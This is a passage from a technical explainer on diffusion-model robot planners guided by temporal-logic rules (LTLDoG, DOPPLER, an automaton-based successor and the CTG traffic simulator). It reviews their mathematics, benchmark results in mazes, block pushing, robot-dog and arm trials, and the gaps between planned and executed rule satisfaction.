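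With softened robustness, the exact distribution would also trade safety against plausibility. Suppose the guidance weights the safe walk 1.8 times as heavily as the unsafe one, as in the example in metres, but the unsafe walk is ten times as likely under the diffusion model. The planner would then produce the unsafe walk more than five times as often as the safe one. Strengthening the guidance changes the odds but leaves some probability of violation. In their 2025 work on certified guidance, Giacomarra, Hosseini and Paoletti use neural network verification to find regions of a generative model's input noise from which every output satisfies an STL formula. They contrast this with guidance methods that lack such a certificate.

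### What the step size controls

In LTLDoG, the extra strength comes from the step size $\zeta_i$. If the program simply added the satisfaction term to the score in Diffuser's sampler, the sampler would multiply it by $(1-\alpha_i)/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$. This is the step size that corresponds to the likelihood $e^f$. Any other choice corresponds to $e^{\lambda_i f}$, with

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\zeta_i \sqrt{\alpha_i}}{1-\alpha_i}$$

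At a denoising step with $\beta_i = 0.01$, for example, a step size of $\zeta_i = 1$ makes the guidance about 100 times as strong as the derivation prescribes. If $\zeta_i$ stays fixed while the amount of noise $\beta_i$ changes, this ratio changes during denoising. The step size must also compensate for the unit of distance, so a value that works on one map may make the guidance far too weak or too strong on another.

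If the guidance step is too small, the plan stays close to the unguided model's output and still violates the formula. Too large a step can move the noisy trajectory into a region outside the diffusion network's training data, where the network's score is unreliable, and so is the clean estimate that the next guidance step depends on. Later denoising steps may bring the trajectory back towards a plausible one, but the last few change it too little to correct a large displacement.

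The covariance in the LTLDoG-S gradient helps only with small moves. It identifies straight-line directions in which the possible plans vary, but the set of plausible plans curves around walls and corners, so a long move in an initially reasonable direction can leave that set.

Feng and colleagues show one plan from LTLDoG-S that the agent cannot follow. They suspect this happens because the evaluator measures straight-line distance to each region, so its gradient can point towards the kitchen through a wall. They expect LTLDoG-R to have less trouble because its second network learns from noisy versions of real trajectories, and its gradient should lead to places where robustness and plausibility are both high. This advantage depends on staying near the training data, since the second network's predictions are also unreliable elsewhere.

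LTLDoG suggests adapting the step size at each denoising step so that the trajectory remains valid according to the evaluator. This could keep the guidance strong enough to satisfy the rule, but it does not limit the damage to the motion, because the evaluator checks only the propositions in the formula. If the formula omits the walls, the adapted step size can be large enough to push the plan through one.

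## How LTLDoG did in mazes, block pushing and on a robot dog

Feng and colleagues tested LTLDoG on two simulated benchmarks and on a robot dog. In most tests the guided plans usually obeyed the rule, but in the mazes the agent's actual motion obeyed it less often. The gap was widest for rules about order in the largest maze. Later systems set out to improve on these 2024 results. For example, Meng and Yin's *LTLDiff* (2026) uses LTLDoG-R as a baseline for tasks in which several robots handle objects together.

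### Keeping out of three blocks

The first benchmark is Maze2D, from D4RL, a public collection of recorded data. An agent steers a ball through a maze, and in the recordings it travels to one random goal after another with no rule to obey. Feng and colleagues trained Diffuser on the unmodified data. LTLDoG guides the same network, so any difference between the planners comes from the guidance.

In the avoidance task, three separate blocks of the largest maze were marked unsafe. The paper gives the rule as □¬(*p*<sub>L</sub> ∧ *p*<sub>M</sub> ∧ *p*<sub>R</sub>), where the letters stand for the left, middle and right blocks. As written, this forbids only being in all three blocks at once, which is impossible. The tests must have applied the intended rule, □(¬*p*<sub>L</sub> ∧ ¬*p*<sub>M</sub> ∧ ¬*p*<sub>R</sub>), because every planner would have scored 100% under the printed one.

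The comparison included SafeDiffuser, which corrects trajectories during denoising to keep them out of fixed regions but cannot handle rules about order. Feng and colleagues slightly reshaped the blocks to suit SafeDiffuser's method. They ran 10 groups of 100 trials and averaged the results. They also compared the greedy controller with the more careful one.

| Planner | Plans that satisfy the rule | Runs that satisfy it, greedy controller | Runs that satisfy it, careful controller | Reward, greedy | Reward, careful |
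|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 9.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 142.2 | 92.1 |
| SafeDiffuser | 99.4% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 135.8 | 131.9 |
| LTLDoG-S | 99.0% | 73.0% | 90.6% | 97.3 | 36.2 |
| LTLDoG-R | 98.8% | 92.0% | 99.6% | 127.1 | 76.4 |

The reward ignores violations and tends to be lower for longer routes.

Almost all of SafeDiffuser's plans avoid the blocks, yet its runs are hardly safer than the unguided planner's. Feng and colleagues found that its plans were discontinuous, because it made local corrections near a block without finding a route around it. If one planned position lies just before a block and the next lies just beyond it, both are safe, but the agent has to cross the block between them. LTLDoG was able to plan a detour.

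LTLDoG's plans can also run through walls, because its formula covers the three blocks but not the walls. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (2026) compares ten other diffusion planners in the same maze, nine of them with constraints. All nine enforce the forbidden regions but likewise rely on the learned model to avoid the walls, and none guarantees a feasible path in continuous time.

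The careful controller made both LTLDoG variants much safer, but part of this gain may come from agents that got stuck. The reward of LTLDoG-S fell by almost two thirds, compared with about one third for Diffuser, which suggests that many LTLDoG-S agents reached the goal very late or not at all. The careful controller keeps steering towards the next planned position even if it is behind a wall, and an agent stuck at a wall never enters a forbidden block. LTLDoG's satisfaction rates do not distinguish such runs from successful ones. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026), which uses the same maze with one unsafe region, counts wall collisions, entries into the unsafe region and timeouts separately.

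### Visiting regions in order

A harder test used 200 random "until" formulas about six regions of each maze. The formulas set the order of visits and the regions to avoid along the way. Feng and colleagues took the formula generator from *LTL2Action* (2021), a study of agents that learn by trial and error to follow temporal-logic instructions. They used 160 of the formulas to train LTLDoG-R's second network and held back the other 40. The table gives the results for those 40.

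| Maze (steps per plan) | Diffuser, planned | Diffuser, executed | LTLDoG-S, planned | LTLDoG-S, executed | LTLDoG-R, planned | LTLDoG-R, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped (256) | 33.9% | 34.1% | 82.7% | 56.6% | 57.7% | 52.1% |
| Medium (384) | 11.6% | 10.1% | 68.4% | 28.7% | 43.3% | 30.6% |
| Large (512) | 11.6% | 11.5% | 66.6% | 24.9% | 57.5% | 39.0% |

In the large maze, LTLDoG-S satisfied the formula in 66.6% of plans but only 24.9% of executions, so at least three in five of the satisfying plans failed when the agent tried to follow them. LTLDoG-R's rate fell by about a third, from 57.5% to 39.0%. LTLDoG-S had the higher planning satisfaction in every maze but the higher execution satisfaction only in the smallest.

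In the large maze, LTLDoG-R did somewhat better on the training formulas than on unseen ones, with 66.9% in planning and 47.4% in execution. The unseen formulas were probably harder, since LTLDoG-S, which doesn't learn from formulas, showed a similar difference. It scored 73.8% on the training formulas and 66.6% on the unseen ones in planning, and 32.6% and 24.9% in execution. LTLDoG-R's second network seems to handle new formulas from the same template well.

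Feng and colleagues do not report testing LTLDoG-R on formulas longer than those it was trained on. *LTL2Action* includes such a test, using avoidance formulas with up to six levels of nesting after training on at most three.

The agent's starting position or the layout of the walls and regions made some formulas impossible to satisfy, so even a plan that satisfied one would fail when executed. Other formulas were trivial to satisfy from some starting positions, which helps explain why Diffuser satisfied some of them without guidance.

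Impossible formulas probably explain only a small part of the gap. Feng and colleagues' next planner, even in a simplified version, satisfied 88.4% of unseen formulas in execution in the large maze. But that planner can continue past LTLDoG's fixed plan length of 512 steps, so some formulas may have been possible to satisfy, but not within that limit. In the U-shaped maze, longer plans improved LTLDoG's satisfaction rates, because visiting several regions on the way takes more steps than going straight to the goal.

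Feng and colleagues also tested whether LTLDoG-R needs robustness values by training a version of the second network on labels that recorded only whether a trajectory satisfied the formula. On unseen formulas in the U-shaped maze, execution satisfaction was 34.1% for Diffuser, 41.8% for this version and 52.1% for the version trained on robustness values. They suggest that the real-valued labels work better because they carry more information.

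### Pushing a block

In PushT, the second benchmark, a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and orientation. Here LTLDoG steers Diffusion Policy instead of Diffuser. The actions are the next positions of the arm's tip, and the rules concern circular regions on the table.

The original 206 expert demonstrations were enough to learn the pushing task, but they had too little variety for guidance to work, because experts who go straight to the target rarely make the detours and extra visits that a formula may require. Feng and colleagues rotated and flipped the demonstrations, then used a trained Diffusion Policy to push the block on to the original target. This increased the dataset to 6,686 trajectories and the average length from 125 steps to 289. They trained a new diffusion model on the larger dataset, still without the rules, and used it for both the unguided baseline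 and LTLDoG.

When the rule was to stay out of certain regions, both LTLDoG variants satisfied it in 85.6% of cases, compared with 34.8% for the unguided policy. The final overlap between the block and its target, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell modestly, from 0.941 to 0.890 with LTLDoG-S and 0.842 with LTLDoG-R.

Rules about order were harder. Feng and colleagues generated 36 "until" formulas about four regions and again held back a fifth of them, so only about seven were unseen.

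| Planner | Training formulas satisfied | Unseen formulas satisfied | Overlap score, unseen formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 22.9% | 30.7% | 0.371 |
| LTLDoG-S | 28.2% | 43.0% | 0.299 |
| LTLDoG-R | 69.3% | 66.0% | 0.340 |

With so few unseen formulas, the results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points for LTLDoG-S and 20.8 for LTLDoG-R. LTLDoG-S does not learn from the training formulas, so they are just as fair a test of it, and on them it beat the unguided policy by only about five points. LTLDoG-S, the variant that accepts any formula without further training, was therefore of little use for ordering rules in this task.

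The overlap scores are low for every planner, including the unguided policy, which ignores the formula. That policy scored 0.941 in the avoidance task, so the two tests must differ in more than the rule, and their scores are not comparable. The low scores also mean that the 66.0% rate of satisfying the formula is not a rate of completing the task, since a robot can visit the regions in the right order and still leave the block far from its target.

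### On the robot dog

For the trials with the Unitree Go2, Feng and colleagues mapped the lab and an office and rebuilt both in a simulator. They recorded the simulated dog walking for 260,000 time steps in the lab and 308,000 in the office. The rules took four forms, all from a list that GPT-4 wrote: never enter a region, visit two regions in any order, visit two regions in a fixed order, and avoid one region until the dog has visited another.

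In each room, the real dog followed six plans from Diffuser and six from LTLDoG-S. The 96 runs work out to 24 for each planner in each room. With LTLDoG-S, the dog satisfied the rule in 91.67% of runs in the lab (22 of 24) and 95.83% in the office (23 of 24), and it reached its goal at the same rates. With Diffuser, it reached the goal in every run but never satisfied the rule.

These rates mainly show that the dog can follow a good plan, because Feng and colleagues selected a sample for each formula based on its feasibility before running it on the real dog. They do not measure how reliably LTLDoG-S generates good plans. Before this selection, 85.8% of LTLDoG-S's trajectories satisfied their formulas in simulation, compared with 2.9% of Diffuser's. For rules that went beyond plain avoidance, LTLDoG-S's rate was 96.5% in the lab and 66.7% in the office. When Feng and colleagues later retested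 with more complex rules, LTLDoG satisfied 70% in the lab and 30% in the office.

The description of one office rule does not match its formula. The description requires the dog to visit the seat and then the door before going to its goal, but the printed formula, ◇(*Door* ∧ ◇*Seat*), requires the door first and the seat afterwards. If the program used this formula, a dog that followed the description would have broken the rule unless it returned to the seat.

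### Why satisfying plans failed

Feng and colleagues suspect that LTLDoG-S is more likely than LTLDoG-R to push a plan off the data manifold, the set of trajectories that resemble the training data. The maze results fit this suspicion, since LTLDoG-R's satisfaction rate fell by a smaller proportion than LTLDoG-S's between planning and execution in all three mazes. They don't prove it, because the rates don't show whether a run failed at a wall, between two planned positions or through poor control.

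Learned guidance can also leave room for improvement. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) tests Diffuser with a learned reward estimate guiding the planner, and adds a projection towards the data manifold. In one set of experiments, the projection raised the average reward in every task, with especially large gains where the data made both the planner and the reward estimate hard to learn.

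Limited training data makes the problem worse. LTLDoG generally cannot generate realistic trajectories when the surroundings or the goal are far from the training examples. A new rule may also require a detour that the model cannot piece together from the trajectories it was trained on. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend datasets with a variety of complex behaviour, but someone has to collect this data before knowing the rules.

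LTLDoG also plans in an open loop, generating the whole trajectory once for the robot to follow without replanning. Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the formula, whose value depends on the entire trajectory. If the dog drifts off course or someone moves it, the plan stays the same, and the next stretch may lead through a forbidden region. The researchers proposed replanning at short intervals, which requires a way to evaluate a formula on an incomplete trajectory.

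## Tracking the rule while the robot moves

Two later systems replan as the robot moves. They generate a short piece of motion, let the robot carry it out, update the rule according to what happened, and then generate the next piece. DOPPLER, the planner from *Diffusion Meets Options* (Feng et al., ICRA 2025), updates the rule by rewriting its formula. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris et al., August 2026) tracks the rule with an automaton.

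In both systems, a diffusion model generates several candidate pieces of motion without any information about the rule, and the program then uses the rule to pick one.

### What remains of a formula

DOPPLER rewrites formulas using progression, a technique Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) developed in *Using Temporal Logics to Express Search Control Knowledge for Planning* for a planner that builds plans one action at a time and has to discard bad partial plans early. They prove that a run satisfies a formula from one step onward exactly when it satisfies the progressed formula from the next step onward. A program can therefore keep only the rewritten formula and discard the record of where the robot has been.

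One of the rules from DOPPLER's trials on the robot dog is

$$\varphi = \neg \textit{Table}\ \mathsf{U}\ \big(\textit{Screen} \wedge \psi\big), \qquad \psi = \neg \textit{Kitchen}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{Door}$$

In words, the dog avoids the table until it reaches the screen, and then avoids the kitchen until it reaches the door. Assume that the four regions do not overlap. On open floor, progression returns φ unchanged. When the dog reaches the screen, the rule for "until" gives

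$$\mathrm{prog}(\{\textit{Screen}\}, \varphi) = (\mathrm{true} \wedge \psi) \vee (\mathrm{true} \wedge \varphi) = \psi \vee \varphi$$

The original formula φ is still there as an alternative. The table gives the result of every further step.

| Remaining formula | Dog at table | Dog at screen | Dog in kitchen | Dog at door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | false | ψ ∨ φ | φ | φ |
| ψ ∨ φ | ψ | ψ ∨ φ | φ | true |
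| ψ | ψ | ψ | false | true |

The second row shows that the formula is weaker than its description in words. If the dog enters the kitchen after reaching the screen, the remaining formula is φ, not *false*. The dog can then return to the screen and try the second half again, and the whole run still satisfies the rule. If the kitchen must stay off limits after the first visit to the screen, the formula has to be (¬*Table* ∧ ¬*Screen*) U (*Screen* ∧ ψ), so that only the first visit counts. The nested "until" formulas in the maze experiments have the same loophole.

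Sometimes progression does remove the old formula. *LTL2Action* gives the example ◇(*Red* ∧ ◇*Green*), "go to red and then to green", which progresses to ◇*Green* once the agent reaches red. Any run that satisfies the original formula from that point also satisfies the shorter one, so keeping both is redundant.

When progression returns *false*, no continuation can satisfy the rule. But progression can fail to detect that a rule has become impossible to satisfy, because it only processes the labels of steps that have already happened. Bacchus and Kabanza give the example of a plan that uses up a resource it will need later. The "eventually" requirement stays in the formula even though it can no longer be met. Progression also returns ◇(*Kitchen* ∧ ¬*Kitchen*) unchanged at every step, even though it is a contradiction.

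A logical check can catch the contradiction. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests after each step whether any continuation could satisfy the remaining formula. It can therefore distinguish a rule that the robot has not yet fulfilled from one that it can never fulfil. The monitor would still miss a locked kitchen door, because the formula contains no information about doors or walls.

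DOPPLER also restricts the rules a user can give. It works with co-safe formulas, for which every satisfying run has a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction whatever happens next. "Never enter the server room" is not co-safe, because the robot could always enter later, so progression never returns *true*. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for agents that learn to follow temporal-logic instructions, notes the same limit in *LTL2Action*, where progression signals success only if the formula becomes *true* after finitely many steps. A user can limit the prohibition, as in "stay out of the server room until you reach the charger", but it then stops applying once the robot reaches the charger.

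### Learning which motion helps

DOPPLER chooses between candidate motions by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices lead to good results. This normally requires the current state to contain everything relevant to the next choice. The robot's position alone is not enough, because a step towards the kitchen may be harmless before the dog reaches the screen but a setback afterwards. Feng and colleagues therefore define the state as a pair, $\langle s, \varphi \rangle$, of the robot's physical state and the remaining formula. At each time step, the physical state changes according to physics, and progression updates the formula.

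The reward is +1 when the formula becomes *true*, −1 when it becomes *false* and 0 at every other step. The program makes its choices among options, a term from reinforcement learning for short behaviours that run to their end once started. In DOPPLER, an option is a generated piece of trajectory $k$ steps long. A neural network called the critic estimates how much reward the robot can expect if it follows option $o$ now and the best available options later. This value, $Q$, should satisfy

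$$Q\big(\langle s_0, \varphi\rangle, o\big) = r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q\big(\langle s_k, \varphi_k\rangle, o'\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward earned during the option and $\varphi_k$ is what remains of the formula after it. (If the outcome of an option is uncertain, the right-hand side is an average.) The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Progression does not look ahead, but the critic partly makes up for this. If the recorded motion contains no route from the dog's position to the kitchen, a well-trained critic should give every option there a low value, even though the formula is still "eventually *Kitchen*".

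Feng and colleagues train the critic entirely on recorded motion, so the robot never has to break a rule to learn. For each training example, the program takes a short piece of a recording and a random formula, runs progression over the piece, and calculates the reward and the remaining formula. The recording need not relate to the formula, so the same walk past the screen can satisfy one rule, violate another and be irrelevant to a third. The random formulas include the partly fulfilled ones that progression produces from the training set, because the critic will have to handle these during a run.

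To estimate the value of what comes next, the program generates a batch of options from the end of the recorded piece and takes the highest value among them. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Over many examples, value spreads backwards from the moment of success to the steps that led to it. This is how the critic can link pieces from different recordings into a sequence that no recording contains.

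DOPPLER needs only yes-or-no labels, such as whether the dog was in the kitchen, while LTLDoG-S needs a differentiable distance to every region. But DOPPLER's critic receives the formula through the same type of graph network as LTLDoG-R, and Feng and colleagues report good results only for new formulas that share the template of the training formulas. A rule of a new form may therefore require retraining the critic, though not the diffusion model.

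A reward of −1 discourages violations without forbidding them, and the discount also favours short routes. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a safe route that fulfils the rule after 100 steps has a value of $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. A 50-step route that breaks the rule with probability $q$ at the end has a value of about $0.61(1-2q)$. The critic assigns the shorter route a higher value as long as $q$ is below about 20%. This may be a reasonable trade for a rule about the order of deliveries, but an engineer would have to change the reward for a rule that protects people.

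### Making the candidates different

DOPPLER evaluates only action sequences generated by the diffusion model, which resemble the recorded motion. The critic was trained only on these recordings, and its value estimates for anything else can be badly wrong. A search over all possible action sequences for the highest value would tend to find ones that the critic overestimates.

A batch of such options may have little variety. If most recorded walks turn left at a junction, most of the generated ones will too, and the program may have no right turn to pick when the rule requires one. A much larger batch would help but take longer to generate.

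Feng and colleagues solve this with the same mathematics that LTLDoG uses for its formula. At each denoising step, the program uses Tweedie's formula to estimate the clean version of every option in the batch. It puts the cosine similarity of each pair into a matrix $L$, then nudges each noisy option along the gradient of $\log \det L$, which makes the options less alike.

For two options with similarity $c$, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and $c$ elsewhere, so the determinant is $1 - c^2$. The determinant is zero for identical options, and its logarithm falls without limit as $c$ approaches 1. The derivative of $\log(1-c^2)$ is $-2c/(1-c^2)$, so the push separating the options is about 75 times as strong at a similarity of 0.99 as at 0.5. It moves near-duplicates apart quickly and leaves options that already differ close to what the diffusion model would have generated without it.

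As an alternative, Feng and colleagues tried guiding the denoising with the critic's gradient to push every option in the batch toward a high value. This produced poor trajectories, which they attribute to a mismatch between the gradient and the denoising updates. In the large maze, successful runs on unseen formulas took an average of 906 steps with critic guidance, 647 with ordinary sampling and 517 with diversity sampling.

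### DOPPLER in mazes and on the robot dog

Feng and colleagues tested DOPPLER with the same kinds of formulas as LTLDoG. On the training formulas, 95.3% of its plans satisfied the rule in the medium maze and 95.4% in the large one, compared with 77.9% and 73.8% for LTLDoG-S.

DOPPLER improved execution more than planning. Even without diversity sampling, it satisfied 89.5% of unseen formulas in planning and 88.4% in execution in the large maze, whereas LTLDoG-R had dropped from 57.5% in planning to 39.0% in execution. DOPPLER generates each piece from the agent's actual position, so small tracking errors have little time to build up. By the paper's count, 5.4% of DOPPLER's executions failed. The remaining 6% or so presumably ran out of time before satisfying or breaking the rule.

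In the block-pushing task PushT, DOPPLER satisfied 87.4% of the training formulas and 94.1% of the unseen ones, while LTLDoG-R satisfied 71.9% and 62.9%. There were only about seven unseen formulas, and they may be easier, since the unguided policy also did better on them (32.8% against 21.8%). The block's final overlap with its target was only 0.432, so the arm usually obeyed the rule but did not complete the task well.

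The trials on the Unitree Go2 robot dog tested recovery directly. In half of the conditions, the researchers moved the dog by hand to a different position at a moment they chose during the run. Each planner made 80 runs, or 20 per condition if they were evenly divided.

| Room and condition | LTLDoG | DOPPLER |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, undisturbed | 70% | 95% |
| Lab, moved by hand | 45% | 95% |
| Office, undisturbed | 30% | 95% |
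| Office, moved by hand | 15% | 85% |

When the researchers put the dog down near a forbidden region, LTLDoG tended to break the rule because it kept to its old plan, whereas DOPPLER generated new options from the new position. DOPPLER's few failures were mostly in places the training data did not cover, where the diffusion model had difficulty generating valid options. DOPPLER may also find no suitable option if no combination of recorded pieces leads from the dog's position to the next region.

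DOPPLER also improved undisturbed runs, especially in the office. The rule there was ¬*Door* U (*Corridor* ∧ (¬*Table* U *Seat*)), and in the example Feng and colleagues illustrate, LTLDoG could not generate a valid plan. Much of DOPPLER's advantage therefore comes from building a long task out of short pieces, not only from correcting errors.

### Why "light on" gives no gradient

So far the propositions have mostly described where a robot is. Many household tasks depend instead on the state of an object, such as whether a light is on. Zoellner and colleagues show why robustness is a poor guide for such propositions. For a target region, a program can use the distance that remains. For a light with only two states, the natural choice is

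$$r_{\text{light}}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the light is on in } s \\ -1 & \text{if it is off} \end{cases}$$

The robustness of "eventually *light on*" is the maximum of this value over the trajectory. If the light stays off, the robustness is −1 whether the robot's finger misses the switch by a millimetre or the arm moves in the opposite direction. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Softening the maximum does not help, because all the values going into it are the same.

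An engineer could add a term for the distance between the finger and the switch, but each new object would need its own term. A drawer's, for example, would be based on the handle and the direction of the pull. Such terms also encode how to carry out the task, which the robot was supposed to learn from demonstrations.

DOPPLER avoids the problem in principle, because its critic learns from yes-or-no labels. But the critic has to learn about formulas as well as motion, and the number of formulas grows quickly. With $M$ propositions, there are $M^K$ instructions of the form "do these $K$ things in order" if repeats are allowed, so ten propositions and five events give 100,000. DOPPLER doesn't need to train on every one, since its critic can generalise and also trains on partly fulfilled formulas. Zoellner and colleagues instead remove formulas from training altogether.

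### Predicting the next event

The system has two learned parts, both trained on the same demonstrations. An ordinary diffusion policy generates action chunks from the current observation, and a predictor estimates what a chunk will lead to.

To train the predictor, the program takes a moment in a demonstration and finds the next time the set of true propositions changes. If the arm is moving towards the switch, the next change may be that the light comes on, perhaps long after the current chunk has ended. The predictor receives the state, the current labels and the chunk, and learns to output a probability for each proposition in that next set of labels. A movement towards the switch therefore gets a high probability for *light on* before the light comes on, which provides a measure of progress that robustness could not.

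At test time, software compiles the formula into an automaton. Each automaton state $q$ receives a score

$$v(q) = \gamma^{d(q)}$$

where $d(q)$ is the smallest number of transitions from $q$ to an accepting state, one that counts towards satisfying the formula. Accepting states have a score of 1, and states from which the automaton can no longer accept have a score of 0. The program then repeats a short cycle:

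1. The diffusion policy generates a batch of candidate chunks from the latest observation.
2. The predictor estimates the next labels for each chunk.
3. The program converts these estimates into probabilities for the next automaton state and calculates the expected value of $v$.
4. The robot executes the chunk with the highest expected value.
5. The program reads the actual labels and updates the automaton.

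Because the predictor only estimates the next event, the demonstrations don't need to contain the whole task. After the light comes on, the automaton moves to a new state, and the same predictor can identify chunks that lead to the drawer. The method can also handle "never enter" rules, as long as the forbidden place was one of the propositions in training. The automaton for such a rule stays in an accepting state until the robot enters that place, so a chunk's score is 1 minus the estimated probability of entering it next.

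An automaton can be slow to build because its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Winkler and colleagues compared automata with progression on thousands of pairs of formulas and traces, allowing three minutes for each pair. Progression, combined with their satisfiability check, handled 18% more cases than automata did, mainly because the automata for many large formulas took too long to build. When both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. A program that ran both in parallel and switched to the automaton once it was ready handled about 30% more cases than the automaton alone. For robot rules with a few regions, either method should be fast enough.

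The scoring has a weakness that matters for safety. The predictor outputs a separate probability for each proposition, and the program multiplies them as if they were independent. Take the rule ¬*Passageway* U *Kitchen* again, and let γ be 0.9. The dog is on open floor and has two candidate chunks. The first leads to the kitchen 90% of the time and into the passageway 10% of the time. The second leads to the kitchen 60% of the time and to a charger, which is harmless, 40% of the time. With the true probabilities, the scores are

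$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.96$$

so the program should choose the safe chunk. Treating the propositions as independent changes the first score to

$$0.9 \times 1 + (0.1 \times 0.9) \times 0.9 + (0.1 \times 0.1) \times 0 = 0.981$$

The program now picks the chunk with a 10% risk of violation because it calculates the risk as 1%. It assigns most of the passageway's probability to an impossible case in which the dog is in the kitchen and the passageway at once. Zoellner and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can be inaccurate when a transition depends on a combination of propositions, and suggest predicting complete sets of labels.

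The controller is also greedy. It predicts only one event ahead, and the distance $d(q)$ counts transitions in the automaton regardless of what the robot can physically do. If a formula allows either of two tasks, the controller may head for the one with fewer remaining events even if an obstacle makes it impossible. Zoellner and colleagues state that they do not guarantee that every formula will be satisfied. Predicting several events ahead would reduce the problem, but the demonstrations would have to contain longer sequences.

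### Retesting the earlier planners

Zoellner and colleagues compared their system with LTLDoG, DOPPLER and TeLoGraF, a flow-matching planner that takes the formula as input. They also built a baseline, STL-GPC, which samples chunks from the same diffusion policy as their system but ranks them by the robustness of the predicted states.

The first test used a point agent on a flat map with four coloured regions. All systems learned from 10,000 scripted demonstrations, each going to a single region. The new system generated 32 candidates at a time, and its predictor had only 3,404 parameters. It succeeded every time when instructed to visit one to five regions in order. LTLDoG and TeLoGraF rarely succeeded on any but the shortest instructions. DOPPLER did better, but its success rate fell as the sequence grew. The table gives execution satisfaction for three harder instructions, with 50 runs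 each.

| Instruction | LTLDoG | STL-GPC | DOPPLER | Zoellner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid green until red and blue are done, then visit six regions in order | 0% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Complete either of two sequences of eight visits | 0% | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| Keep returning to all four regions (judged over two rounds) | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

These results do not support a general ranking, because Zoellner and colleagues adapted the older systems themselves and used single-goal demonstrations, which suit their own design. LTLDoG generates a whole trajectory that resembles its training data. Its original maze data ran from goal to goal, but no demonstration here resembles a tour of eight regions. Feng and colleagues designed DOPPLER for co-safe formulas, and the third instruction is not one. The retest still shows that LTLDoG needs longer demonstrations for longer rules,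 which limits how freely a user can add rules after training.

The second test used CALVIN, a simulated robot arm at a desk with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. The systems learned from six hours of play, in which people operated the arm without a set task. The researchers began with seven single goals, such as turning the light off or closing the drawer.

For these goals, the state sequences that LTLDoG and TeLoGraF generated satisfied the formula in 100% of trials, but the robot seldom achieved the goal when it executed the accompanying actions. Both planners generate states and actions together, and the states include the drawer's position and whether the light is on. Guidance can therefore directly change the drawer's planned position without producing an arm movement that would close the drawer. The learned model should keep states and actions consistent, but it evidently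 didn't keep them consistent enough here.

This failure is harder to detect than a plan that runs through a wall. All of these plans would have passed a check of their generated states against the formula, even with exact robustness. Only a separate prediction of what the actions would do, or a trial on the robot, could have exposed the problem. Planning satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of safety when the propositions concern objects that the robot has to move.

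Zoellner and colleagues' predictor learns from what happened after each recorded action, so it cannot get a high score by editing the planned state of the drawer. Their system did much better on the single goals. It also satisfied six longer instructions, with choices, conditions, branches and repetition, in 94.3% of runs on average. However, the predictor had the advantage of receiving the simulator's exact state, which a real robot would lack, while the diffusion policy worked from camera images and the arm's own sensors.

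### Adding a constraint after training

The formula can change freely at test time, but it can only use propositions that were in the predictor's training labels. These can't cover a forbidden zone marked on the desk after training. For such cases, Zoellner and colleagues return to robustness in an optional refinement step. After the program has picked a chunk, this step predicts the chunk's effect with a learned dynamics model and adjusts the actions to raise the robustness of the new constraint. This avoids the difficulty with the light because distance to a zone has a useful gradient.

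They tested the refinement on three combinations of a task and a constraint in CALVIN, again with 50 runs for each.

| Task and added constraint | Both satisfied without refinement | Both satisfied with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the switch while avoiding a region | 42% | 98% |
| Move the door while holding the gripper at a set angle | 0% | 82% |
| Close the drawer with the gripper open | 0% | 98% |

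The average rose from 14% to 92.7%. The two zeros suggest that the diffusion policy almost never obeyed those constraints by chance, so picking among its chunks would not have been enough. Small changes to the actions were evidently sufficient to satisfy the constraint without spoiling the task. The published procedure does not guarantee this in general, because it does not score the chunk against the automaton again after changing it. With the angle constraint, nearly one run in five still failed.

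The last tests used a real UR5e robot arm and a box of crackers. In 130 demonstrations, the arm picked up the box, poured into the left bowl, the right bowl or both, and put the box down. The diffusion policy used camera images, and a separate vision system tracked the box so that the program could assign labels. Four rules had 20 trials each, and they included pouring into a chosen bowl, avoiding an unsafe region on the way, and keeping the box upright until it was near the bowl. The new system did substantially better than STL-GPC on these rules. A fifth rule required the arm to keep alternating between the bowls, and the arm completed three full cycles in all five trials.

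## Guidance by rules with distances and deadlines

A speed limit gives a diffusion model a gradient to follow, which a rule scored only as met or broken does not. A car that exceeds the limit by 3 metres per second scores worse than one that exceeds it by 1, and slight braking improves either score. Researchers first used such rules, written in signal temporal logic (STL), to guide diffusion models in traffic simulation, two years before LTLDoG.

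### Simulated drivers that follow rules

Developers test self-driving cars in simulated traffic. Simulators with hand-written driving rules are easy to control, but their traffic doesn't look very human. Models trained on recorded driving produce realistic traffic but don't let the user request a particular behaviour. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) tried to combine realism and control in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*. Their system, CTG, learned from nuScenes, a dataset of 5.5 hours of driving in two cities, and receives its rules only at test time.

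CTG's diffusion model takes a map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles as input. It denoises only a car's future accelerations $a_t$ and turning rates $\omega_t$. The program then works out the car's position $(x_t, y_t)$, heading $\theta_t$ and speed $v_t$ from a simple vehicle model:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t \cos\theta_t\,\Delta t, \quad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t \sin\theta_t\,\Delta t, \quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega_t\,\Delta t, \quad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t$$

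Guidance can therefore change the car's planned position only by changing how the car drives, whereas LTLDoG's guidance could directly edit the drawer's position in CALVIN. When Zhong and colleagues removed the vehicle model, more than 60% of the vehicles crashed or left the road.

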